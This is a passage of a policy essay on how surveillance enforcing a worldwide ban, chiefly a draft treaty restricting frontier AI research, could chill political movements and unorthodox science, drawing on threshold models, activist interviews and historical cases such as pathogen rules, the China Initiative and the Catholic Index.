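Somebody would also have to measure opposition to a practice, and people may hide their opinions from a government that is watching them. Suppose 4 per cent of people see nothing wrong with the practice, but four in five of them pretend to disapprove. A survey would find 99.2 per cent against it, and the practice would lose its protection because people were afraid to defend it.

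A jury could apply the condition case by case. Bostrom's panel of 100 random citizens is a possible model, but in his version ten votes are enough for further investigation, so the police could still investigate conduct that 90 members consider harmless. If officers instead needed at least 99 votes to intervene, and members voted as the public would, the panel would have about a 74 per cent chance of approving action against conduct that 99 per cent of people oppose. The chance would fall to 4 per cent for conduct that 95 per cent oppose, and to about three in 10,000 for conduct that 90 per cent oppose.

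Such a rule would protect minorities well, and an obvious attempt at mass murder would still get enough votes. But preparations for one are seldom obvious. A clip of someone mixing unfamiliar chemicals would divide the panel, and the government would then be under pressure to require fewer votes.

### How a small chill can stop a movement

Monitoring that kept to its purpose might still make people slightly more cautious about politics, and a small average change can have a large effect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the share of the group that must join a riot, strike or other collective action before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. In a riot, for example, the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. People with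 a threshold of zero are "instigators", who will act alone.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the movement stops growing when it reaches a level at which F(r) = r.

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 join. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone.

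If surveillance raises everyone's threshold by one, the thresholds run from 1 to 100, so nobody goes first and nobody joins. The next table compares these crowds with two whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 13.

| Thresholds in a crowd of 100 | Average threshold | People who join |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each level from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
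| The same, but the person at 1 moves to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but everyone is one higher | 50.5 | 0 |
| Bell curve | 25 | About 100 |
| Bell curve, two points higher | 27 | About 4 |

The result also holds for the bell curves, so it does not require an artificially even spread of thresholds. But a movement is this sensitive only near its tipping point, which for these bell curves is an average threshold of about 26.2. A chill of two points would stop a movement whose average was between 24.2 and 26.2. A movement with an average of 15 would still succeed, and one with an average of 40 would have failed anyway.

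The chill may also delay a movement rather than prevent it. If growing discontent lowers the average threshold by one point a year, a chill that raises it by two points delays the tipping point by two years. The chill prevents the movement only if the discontent fades first, or if people become more cautious as fast as they become more discontented.

The number of instigators also matters. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) finds that movements with a single instigator stall at the very beginning in a moderate or conformist population, because too few people have low thresholds. Suppose that 1 per cent of a city's people are instigators and surveillance halves their number. The chance that a random crowd of 100 contains at least one instigator falls from 63 to 39 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten such crowds contains one is still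 above 99 per cent. A society in which many small groups can start independently is therefore much harder to chill than a single crowd.

People are also less predictable than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally join before their threshold is reached or stay out after it has been passed. The probability that a person takes part is

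p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already taking part, and a smaller m means more randomness. They found that a little randomness often carries a movement across a gap, such as the missing person with a threshold of 1. They suggest that it may also explain surprises such as the Arab Spring, in which movements began although hardly anyone seemed ready to start them.

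Randomness helps less against a chill that affects everyone. With m at 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko use, the formula implies that the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 settles at about 88 participants on average. Raising every threshold by one reduces that average to about 12. A movement of 12 people may survive until conditions improve, but surveillance that made people more careful would probably also make them less likely to act on impulse.

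### Hidden opinions

The threshold model assumes that people can see how many others have joined, but they usually cannot see how many others would like to. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls it "preference falsification" when people publicly support something they privately dislike. In Kuran's model, a person openly joins the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of people expected to support the opposition openly, weighted by their influence. F is the social reward, minus any punishment, for siding with the opposition, and f is the same for siding with the government. The person's private preference, x, runs from 0 for a complete supporter of the government to 1 for a complete opponent, and N measures the satisfaction of being honest about it. Surveillance that exposes opponents to punishment lowers F, so people wait for a larger S before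 they openly oppose the government. A government that nearly everyone dislikes can then appear secure until a minor event persuades a few people to be honest, and others follow.

Kuran uses this to explain why the Iranian revolution surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. In May 1978, Empress Farah had to ask who Khomeini was. Khomeini himself privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and in December 1978 his lieutenants were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

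In the High-tech Panopticon, the government could use AI to estimate from the tags' recordings how many people wanted change, while citizens would still see only each other's public behaviour. The government could then recognise a movement approaching its tipping point and detain or buy off the few people willing to go first. In Granovetter's original crowd, removing one such person would be enough to stop everyone else from joining.

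### What activists report

*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) provides the best detailed evidence on the private stage of organising. It draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, human rights defenders, civil society leaders and journalists. All had experienced direct government surveillance or strongly suspected it.

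They commonly reported censoring themselves. One Ugandan who appeared on television used to speak plainly but now had "to talk in parables", because the station's owner was also afraid. A Zimbabwean artist turned down well-paid work that might have led to trouble with the authorities. Some people had others post for them. One prominent Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets came from people in civil society, government and business who were afraid to raise an issue under their own names. The High-tech Panopticon would make it harder to pass on such messages, since it would monitor people as they wrote them.

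Surveillance also isolated activists. People avoided them in case the authorities noticed the association, and one Ugandan said that even embassies kept contact to a minimum. Granovetter's model suggests that such isolation can keep people from joining a movement. In his example, someone will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined. So far 48 people have, including 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd. If friends count twice, the share who have joined feels like 52.5 per cent, and the person joins. Someone who had avoided those friends for fear of surveillance would count 48 per cent and stay out.

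The most damaging effect was the loss of trust within groups. Activists could not tell which of their friends and colleagues were informers, so they kept plans within small circles. A Zimbabwean activist described giving up large demonstrations in favour of small ones among trusted friends. This protects the organisers but makes it difficult to reach the strangers a mass movement needs.

A system of tags would not need informers, which might spare activists some of this suspicion. But the Zimbabwean activists' precaution of meeting only people they trusted would no longer work, because even a loyal friend would be wearing a camera and a microphone.

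The interviews cannot show how common these effects are. Murray and colleagues chose people who believed that the government had watched them, and had no comparison group of similar activists who did not believe this. Their sample may also have left out activists who had given up politics altogether. Both governments are known for repression, and interviewees in Zimbabwe feared torture and forced disappearance as well as surveillance. Murray and colleagues accept that the size of the effect in less authoritarian countries is unclear.

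Milder policing has had some similar results. Murray and colleagues describe research on British protests against fracking, a method of extracting gas. Police filmed people at a protest camp, and one interviewee said that local people with strong views were too scared to get involved. Landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew permission after police contacted them. Another study found that the presence of informers in an American community under surveillance had broken down trust and left people without places where they felt safe discussing politics. Neither case involved dangers like those in Zimbabwe, so fear of violence cannot be the whole explanation.

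### Movements that grew under surveillance

Surveillance has not always kept movements small. The American civil rights movement won the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 while the FBI was watching Martin Luther King Jr. In Communist Poland, secret police surveillance may even have increased protest.

*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) uses formerly classified records to compare Polish communities with different exposure to secret police officers. More exposed communities were more likely to organise protests but engaged in less sabotage. Because the police may have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble, Hager and Krakowski used an instrumental variable, something that influences where the officers worked but should affect protest in no other way. In an article for the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, Krakowski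 wrote that the most heavily watched places hosted more of the strikes and rallies that marked the founding of the trade union Solidarity. Hager and Krakowski (2024) later corrected three errors in the study, so its exact estimates deserve some caution.

This pattern may arise because surveillance works better against secret acts than public ones. Saboteurs need to stay anonymous, while strikers are safer when more people join them. Surveillance may also give neighbours a shared grievance. Both a ban's enforcers and people worried that the ban would silence its critics might welcome less sabotage and more public protest. But the comparison was between more and less heavily watched places in the same police state, so it does not show that Poles would have protested less if nobody had watched them.

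In East Germany, hundreds of thousands of people marched in 1989 despite the Stasi's informers. Bleiker (1993), in *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany*, quotes a Stasi member as saying that the Stasi had feared the people more than they had reason to fear it. *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* reports a representative survey of Leipzig's population in the autumn of 1990. People were more likely to have demonstrated if they were politically discontented and thought they personally could make a difference. Expecting repression did not affect whether they took part.

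The survey took place a year after the protests, when everyone knew that the government had fallen and the marchers had been safe, so people may have misremembered how frightened they had been. The survey also covers the months in which the movement succeeded. East Germany had no comparable mass protest for 36 years after Soviet troops crushed an uprising in June 1953. If fear of the Stasi prevented one for most of that time, a survey about 1989 could not detect that effect.

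The long silence and the sudden end fit both Kuran's account and the economist Susanne Lohmann's analysis of the Leipzig protests, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) summarises. In Lohmann's model, people judge the strength of the opposition by comparing the turnout at each protest with what they expected. A movement can grow explosively after a small protest that is larger than expected, and can collapse after a big one that falls modestly short. The effect of a chill that kept a few thousand people at home could therefore vary greatly with the turnout others had expected.

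The East German and Polish movements are encouraging for anyone who fears permanent conformity, but they faced governments that relied on people to enforce their rule. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not fire. Human officials may refuse to shoot their neighbours, but the automated police force that Bostrom imagines would have no ties to the protesters, and it could watch a crowd of any size without running out of officers.

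The historical record gives a biased picture of how movements fare under surveillance because it mostly covers those that grew large. A movement that ended because nobody came to its second meeting leaves little evidence.

### Radicalisation

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who writes on global risks, suggests that repression pushes some people into the apocalyptic residual. He names the idea after Ye Wenjie, a Chinese astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade the Earth.

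Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance and policing gradually become totalitarian and radicalise more people. The larger number of potential destroyers would make the world more vulnerable, and the government could respond with more surveillance. He wants policymakers to limit the spread of totalitarian movements and invest in deradicalisation. He expects deradicalisation to be easier with people who turned against a totalitarian government, because their opposition probably reflects some underlying morality.

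The evidence for the circle is thin. A novel can show that such a person is imaginable but not how many exist, and in this one, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire radicalised by environmentalist ideas. Most people who hate their government do not want to destroy humanity. The Polish study also found less sabotage where the secret police were more active, the opposite of what we would expect if secret police simply radicalised people. That result is not decisive, because the police may have made people angrier while preventing them from committing sabotage. It also may not apply to the apocalyptic residual, which consists of people whom the police cannot deter.

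Other research gives the idea limited support. *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation* (2024) suggests one route. If monitoring makes peaceful movements fail repeatedly, some members may give up while others turn to more extreme methods. *Exposing State Repression*, which examines Chinese protesters' online posts, found that 26.4 per cent of those who mentioned repression used language meant to mobilise others, compared with 8.6 per cent of those who did not. These protesters had suffered beatings or arrests, not just surveillance, and calling for support is far less extreme than mass murder.

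Even a strong radicalising effect might not make surveillance counterproductive. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the apocalyptic residual from 8,300 to 16,600 people would raise the risk from Type-1 technologies by only about 8 per cent. If surveillance stops a share c of attempts, it makes successful attacks more frequent only if it also multiplies the number of attempts by more than 1 / (1 − c). Attempts would have to more than double if surveillance stops half of them, and increase more than a hundredfold if it stops 99 per cent.

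The worst kind of surveillance would be oppressive enough to make enemies but miss many of them. A government might end up with such a system if it built one in a hurry after an attack. If it also jailed innocent people on weak evidence, it would give their families a serious grievance. Most of these relatives would presumably blame the government, but if the banned technology were destructive enough, a single relative who blamed everybody could use it to cause a catastrophe.

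## Effects on unorthodox research

A ban's effect on science is harder to judge than its effect on protest, because the ban exists to stop some research. Restricted research is work that a ban forbids or allows only under supervision. Adjacent research, such as the virologist's influenza study described earlier, is permitted but close enough to restricted research in method or subject to attract monitoring.

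A ban can itself prevent valuable research, even if nobody is watching the laboratories. Work on a forbidden virus, for example, might have led to a vaccine. The loss of permitted research close to the banned work comes from the way enforcers look for violations, so better monitoring might reduce it.

### Why unorthodox projects are the most exposed

An inspector can compare a conventional project with hundreds of similar ones that did no harm, but an unorthodox project has no such record, and even the person proposing it may not know where it will lead. Inspectors will therefore misjudge unorthodox projects more often, and they have reason to err towards refusal. An inspector who approves a project that ends in disaster will get the blame, while one who rejects a project that would have produced a new drug will probably never find out.

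Suppose that 70,000 researchers each submit one plan a year and that 5 per cent of the plans use unfamiliar methods. If reviewers wrongly flag 2 per cent of the familiar plans and 30 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, they will raise 1,330 false alarms about familiar plans and 1,050 about unfamiliar ones. Over five years, a researcher who uses unfamiliar methods would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 10 per cent for one who uses familiar methods.

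Someone with an unorthodox project may also have to deal with inspectors without colleagues' support, because few colleagues can explain what the work is for and some may want it stopped. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports surveys of academics in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9 to 25 per cent supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. Among doctoral students the figure was 43 per cent. Technical papers on learning algorithms do not usually provoke such anger, but they might if people believed the work could kill everyone.

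Most unorthodox projects fail, so the harm from deterring them is easy to miss. Suppose that one project in a hundred would lead to an important discovery and that monitoring deters ten of the hundred at random. There is a 90 per cent chance that the successful project goes ahead and the monitoring appears to have done no harm. In the other 10 per cent of cases, the discovery is lost without anyone knowing it was possible.

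Funders and journals already turn away many unorthodox projects, but the scientists they reject can still work alone at weekends or move to a country more open to their ideas. A worldwide ban enforced by monitoring laboratories and computers could remove both options.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

The draft treaty on superintelligence gives the most detailed picture of what such rules might look like. Scher and colleagues restrict research because better algorithms would undermine their limits on computation. Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of work:

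- methods that would make general-purpose AI far more capable or far cheaper to train
- ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, for example across many scattered computers
- better techniques for manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for those chips

Under the draft, an international body would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or "controlled". Controlled activities could continue under monitoring. Governments could not help anyone with prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it.

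These rules would affect many people who do no research themselves. A lecturer would have to decide whether a course on efficient training covered a prohibited topic, and a website that hosts other people's code would have to decide what to take down. Such people gain much less from an unusual piece of work than its author does (a small B in the deterrence formula) but could face a similar penalty (a large L), so they are likely to back out first. An author willing to take the risk may then have nowhere to publish.

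Under Article IX, which deals with verification, each country would have an agency that maintains relationships with researchers in areas "adjacent to restricted research", explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers and track where they work, and the researcher's own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. Auditors from the two countries could also work inside organisations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish from restricted research". Researchers and organisations could be monitored in these ways for working near the boundary, without any evidence of wrongdoing.

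The drafters want to be able to extend the ban beyond machine learning, in case another approach avoids the chip controls. They mention brain-inspired AI, programs that evolve by a kind of natural selection, older methods based on explicit rules, and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. An AI treaty could then cover the work of a neuroscientist who maps brains to understand epilepsy.

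For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. They would treat a novel method as evidence that someone had done restricted research, so scientists would come under suspicion for the novelty that journals normally require. A student could still try a strange idea in a run too small to need approval, but the run might not show the idea's value, since some of the most important improvements pay off only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

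The drafters can reasonably reply that if a new approach could put superintelligence within reach of a small group, unorthodox researchers are the people the ban most needs to watch. It may be impossible to tell whether a strange idea is restricted or only close to restricted work until someone has worked on it. Enforcers must therefore either watch many people whose ideas are harmless or risk missing a dangerous one. For AI, much of the pressure on unorthodox research would be deliberate, even though most of the discouraged projects would have done no harm.

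### Few researchers and an exemption

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to do "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

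The small number of people the ban needs to stop limits the damage, but monitoring would reach more people than that. Besides the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, the drafters count about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and about a million who work for the relevant hardware companies. Suppose the ban stops 10,000 researchers, and the other 60,000 conference attendees work close enough to the boundary to attract monitoring. If a tenth of them moved to safer topics, 6,000 researchers whom the ban did not need to stop would drop their work, which is more people than the leading companies' entire technical staff.

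The exemption protects most of what the public gets from AI, but it gives less protection to researchers who discover something general while working on a particular application. The transformer, for instance, began as a method for machine translation. Under the draft, a translation laboratory that made a comparable discovery would have to report it through a secure channel for "inadvertent discoveries", and the authorities would contain it. The researchers could lose their best result and come under closer observation. Researchers who foresaw this might stop investigating why a program was working unusually well.

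The penalties could be severe. The draft leaves them to each country but says they should be strong enough to deter, and a footnote suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. An honest researcher would not be guilty of that crime but would have to consider that an investigator might misread an experiment.

Governments could ease some of these fears with money. The drafters cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work and in touch with foreign colleagues. A similar programme could keep displaced AI researchers in science, though it would help people with recognised skills more than outsiders with unorthodox ideas.

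### Twenty-eight ways of checking

Controlling hardware would not be enough to enforce these rules. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading AI models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and nobody knows how to find every cluster that small. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) therefore lists 28 mechanisms for checking that researchers comply, but cautions that some may prove undesirable. Scher groups them by target, such as secret projects or declared companies. The next table regroups them by how much they intrude on researchers.

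| What the mechanism examines or controls | Mechanisms | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and finished products | Monitoring chip design tools, chip factories and chip use; limiting chips to approved models; testing AI models for unexplained gains; preventing the development and the spread of AI that can do AI research | 7 |
| What people report or declare | Whistleblowing; orders from leaders to comply; education of researchers; signed statements by employees; records that inspectors can request | 5 |
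| The content of the work | Automated review of code; review of research plans; review before publication; checks of training runs for new methods; checks of training data; monitoring what people ask AI models and what the models answer; keeping existing algorithms and data secret | 7 |
| The person | Interviews; searches; lie detectors; sting operations; spying on known high-risk people and organisations; spying to find unknown ones; resident auditors; software that records what employees do; secured workplaces without personal devices | 9 |

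Sixteen of the 28 involve the content of the work or the person doing it. Monitoring what people ask AI models could affect the most people, because it would cover everyone who uses them, including scientists in unrelated fields.

Rewarding whistleblowers may stop scientists from thinking aloud about half-formed ideas, because any colleague could earn a fortune by reporting them. Scher considers whistleblowing minimally invasive and suggests strong incentives for it, modelled on an American securities programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over US$2 billion since 2010. But the activists whom Murray and colleagues interviewed were badly hurt by not knowing which of their colleagues were informers.

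Registering research plans in advance would reassure people whose projects go as expected, since they would know that the authorities had already approved the work. It would suit exploratory research poorly, because Scher admits that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult, and a scientist who pursues an unexpected result departs from the registered plan. This would hardly matter if an automated system could approve a new plan within minutes, but if approval took months, many people would abandon the unexpected result and finish the original project.

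Scher's list of likely violators includes secret state projects, established AI companies, and researchers with few resources, such as "rogue academics". Scher thinks the academics would probably progress slowly or through an entirely new approach, if at all. An academic with an unusual approach therefore fits the description of a potential violator quite well.

Scher informally estimates that an agreement would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the estimate speculative and sensitive to how credible enforcement is. Most of that reduction would be intended deterrence, but the fears behind it would also affect people doing legal research in adjacent areas. If those fears reduced adjacent research only a tenth as much, it would shrink by 9 to 10 per cent.

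Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could apply the restrictions so badly that they harm research the restrictions don't cover. Scher prefers automated reviews for companies that have declared themselves, with a human involved only when necessary.

### When the boundary has to stay secret

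Researchers can comply with a ban only if they know what it covers, but, as in the "easy nukes" story, a precise rule may itself be an information hazard. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, points out that the mere idea of using a method in a certain way may inspire misuse, a risk Bostrom calls an "idea hazard".

Officials could keep the exact rule secret and answer questions from individual researchers, but their answers would reveal it too. Suppose a process becomes dangerous at one of 1,000 possible temperatures and officials will say whether any proposed experiment is allowed. Ten well-chosen questions would locate the threshold, because each answer halves the remaining range. Refusing to answer only about dangerous projects would reveal just as much, so officials would also have to refuse to answer about harmless ones. To keep the chance that any such refusal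 concerns a dangerous project down to one in ten, they would have to refuse to answer about nine harmless projects for every dangerous one.

Asking whether a project is allowed also tells the authorities who is working near the limits of the ban. Careful researchers will therefore keep well away from those limits, even though they are the ones who would have obeyed a clear rule.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricts "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with data on producing fissile material and using it to generate power, unless officials decide that publication is safe. This rule is called the "born secret" doctrine because the information is secret from the moment it exists. Scher and colleagues explain that a private company can create such data, even by accident.

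A secrecy rule this broad does not reveal which calculation matters, but it hinders harmless work in the same area. In 1954 Congress passed a new act that let private companies see some of the restricted data, to make a civilian nuclear industry possible. Universities kept teaching nuclear physics throughout, so a broad secrecy rule does not necessarily destroy a field.

The government's case against *The Progressive* over its hydrogen bomb article might have settled whether the "born secret" doctrine is compatible with freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case as moot in 1979, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. Someone who independently works out how part of a nuclear weapon functions still cannot be sure whether they have a constitutional right to publish it. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration decide everyday questions about what counts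 as secret, which helps people who are willing to ask.

The draft agreement on superintelligence has a milder version of this problem. Its categories are public, and its research body would answer questions about them. But if someone found a trick that made training a hundred times cheaper, enforcers could not ban it by name without telling every would-be violator what to try. They would have to forbid a whole area of research around it without explaining why.

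### Scientists under security rules

No study has tested a permanent ban, and none completely separates the effects of monitoring from those of what follows it. American rules on dangerous pathogens come closest to testing the effects of monitoring. Investigations of scientists with ties to China combined monitoring with punishment. A political attack on research grants in 2003 shows how scientists react to a threat that nobody carries out. The Catholic Church's ban on certain books is a case of censorship.

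The United States tightened its pathogen rules after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001. Laboratories must register if they hold any of several dozen "select agents", including anthrax and Ebola virus, and the government vets everyone with access. By the end of 2012 it had approved over 13,000 people at more than 400 facilities, according to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015). Morse had helped design an earlier version of the rules.

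In 2010 Dias and colleagues compared the number of research papers with the funding behind them before and after 2002. Morse gives their figures, which include, for comparison, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover.

| Organism | Under the rules? | Papers per US$1 million, before 2002 | Papers per US$1 million, after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
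| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Relative to the unregulated bacterium, anthrax papers became 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers 1.5 times as expensive. The rules probably explain only part of the increase. Funding for the field grew rapidly after 2001, and Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or the rising cost of animal experiments.

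The number of papers on these organisms rose after 2002, as did the number of institutions involved. Evidently, a field can grow under monitoring if a government is determined to fund it. However, many of the new researchers did not stay, and collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. That decline is consistent with a chilling effect on adjacent research, though a single result like this could have other causes.

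Delays were a more obvious harm. In The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a researcher named Hensley recalls that clearance for an army laboratory's highest-security rooms took about a month in 1998. Under the later rules, newcomers waited six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security laboratory. Someone with a well-funded programme can cope with such a wait more easily than someone who wants to try an odd idea for a few weeks.

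Federal prosecutors also used the rules to charge Tomas Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, with "unjustified possession of a select agent" in July 2002. Foral had kept two vials of anthrax-infected animal tissue when a professor told him to clear out a freezer. In Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, the dean of the agricultural college said that graduate students learn to keep such specimens. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2003) reported that scientists had moved to other research because they feared penalties of up to ten years in prison or a US$250,000 fine.

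Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### A few investigations and many worried scientists

In 2018 the American government began two campaigns against undisclosed foreign influence in science. The Justice Department's China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, had universities investigate researchers who might have failed to declare foreign support. Some scientists lost their grants or jobs.

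Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was one of those charged. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Of those who wanted to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which is very close to what Schauer's theory predicts.

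The survey probably exaggerates the fear. It did not use a random sample, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also feared racism outside the laboratory. 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, almost as many as the 67 per cent who chose government investigations.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborated with scientists in China to 78,086 who had collaborated only with scientists in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, those with ties to China published about 2 per cent fewer papers than expected, and citations to their work in the field fell by about 10 per cent.

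By July 2021, disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists. Even if all of them had belonged to the group with ties to China and had stopped publishing, the group's output would have fallen by only about 0.6 per cent, assuming average productivity. Other scientists must have lost output too. Jia and colleagues also found that the effect was no larger at universities where the press had reported an investigation than at others.

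The decline had causes besides fear. In interviews with 12 scientists, Jia and colleagues heard about lost funding, lost access to students, laboratories and equipment in China, and reluctance to start new projects with Chinese colleagues. The pandemic may have contributed, though the decline began in 2019. Citations may also have fallen because others avoided citing these scientists, which would not mean their work had got worse.

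Citations to NIH-funded papers fell more for Asian scientists with ties to China (about 14 per cent) than for other scientists with such ties (about 8 per cent). *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, who became NIH director in 2023, as conceding that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

The treaty's interviews could have similar effects. American and Chinese officials would question scientists about their colleagues and employment, and many of those scientists would have professional ties to the other country. A government could reduce the fear by treating paperwork mistakes leniently, but a ban meant to prevent human extinction would make leniency harder to defend.

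### Disguised and abandoned projects

Scientists may change their plans even when nobody punishes them. In 2003 the House of Representatives rejected, by two votes, an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for studies of sexual behaviour. A congressional staff member later mistakenly sent the NIH a lobbying group's list of 157 researchers whose grants the group opposed. The NIH reviewed every grant and cancelled none.

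Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 of the 162 researchers involved and interviewed 30. Of those surveyed, 51 per cent had since removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from their grant applications. One researcher described the tactic by saying, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Seventeen per cent had dropped studies, and 7 per cent had made them less politically sensitive. Another researcher had switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying married heterosexual couples, which is the kind of substitution that conformity theory predicts.

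Four of the 82 researchers changed jobs, and one of them left academic research. The attack emboldened others, though even they censored themselves. About a tenth were proud to be on the list, and several called it a badge of honour. All but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again, so the controversy mostly affected what they proposed and how they described it. Kempner had no comparison group, and people who had changed their plans may have been more willing to reply.

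Most of the researchers assumed that the lobbyists had found them by searching a public database for keywords. An automated review of research plans under a ban would give scientists the same reason to disguise their projects with harmless-sounding words. Inspectors would then find it harder to tell dangerous projects from innocent ones, and an innocent scientist caught disguising a project would look guilty.

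### Censorship over generations

These studies cover a few years, whereas censorship in Italy lasted for centuries. The Catholic Church issued its first Roman Index of prohibited books in 1559. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, built a database of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's surviving publications in library catalogues and checked which authors the Church had censored.

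They then built a mathematical model of how censorship affects later research. In the model, new authors draw ideas at random from the previous generation's books and keep the best. When censors remove unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer good unorthodox ideas to build on. Its unorthodox books get worse, printers turn to orthodox ones, and the following generation inherits even fewer good unorthodox ideas.

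Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church censored about 18 per cent of unorthodox books. In their model, this was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 52 per cent in 1470–1550 to 29 per cent in 1680–1750. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher, which does not mean 43 per cent more publications. About half of the loss came from talented people moving into work the Church approved of, and the other half from the loss of the censored books themselves.

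In the main version of the model, unorthodox work declines because people inherit fewer unorthodox ideas, not because they fear the Inquisition. A ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research could cause the same kind of decline in adjacent fields that depend on it. Removing fear would not prevent this loss, which could keep growing for as long as the ban lasted.

The estimated size of the effect depends on the model, and Italy had other troubles, including wars, plagues and the shift of trade to the Atlantic. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the fall in Italian incomes did only about a quarter as much damage as censorship, but income may not reflect all of those troubles.

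The median Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the British and Irish median rose from 77 to 137. The Church had tried to suppress heliocentrism, atomism and infinitesimal calculus, but scholars in northern Europe could go on developing them, so the ideas survived in Europe even though Italy lost its lead. Under a worldwide ban, unorthodox researchers would have no other country in which to continue their work.

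## Monitoring designed to reveal only violations

Under a worldwide ban, unorthodox researchers' freedom to work would depend on how much the enforcers could see. The enforcers need to know only whether somebody is breaking the ban. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can clear a suitcase without revealing what the owner packed. The fourth premise of the argument against enforcement is that a ban's monitoring could not be this narrow, either because narrow monitoring would miss violations or because people would not believe in its limits. Engineers have made much progress on the first problem for a few technologies, but the second has proved harder.

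### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as one example of structured transparency, which means arranging a system so that each party learns only the facts it is entitled to. The secret ballot is an ancient case, because everybody learns the total but not how a neighbour voted.

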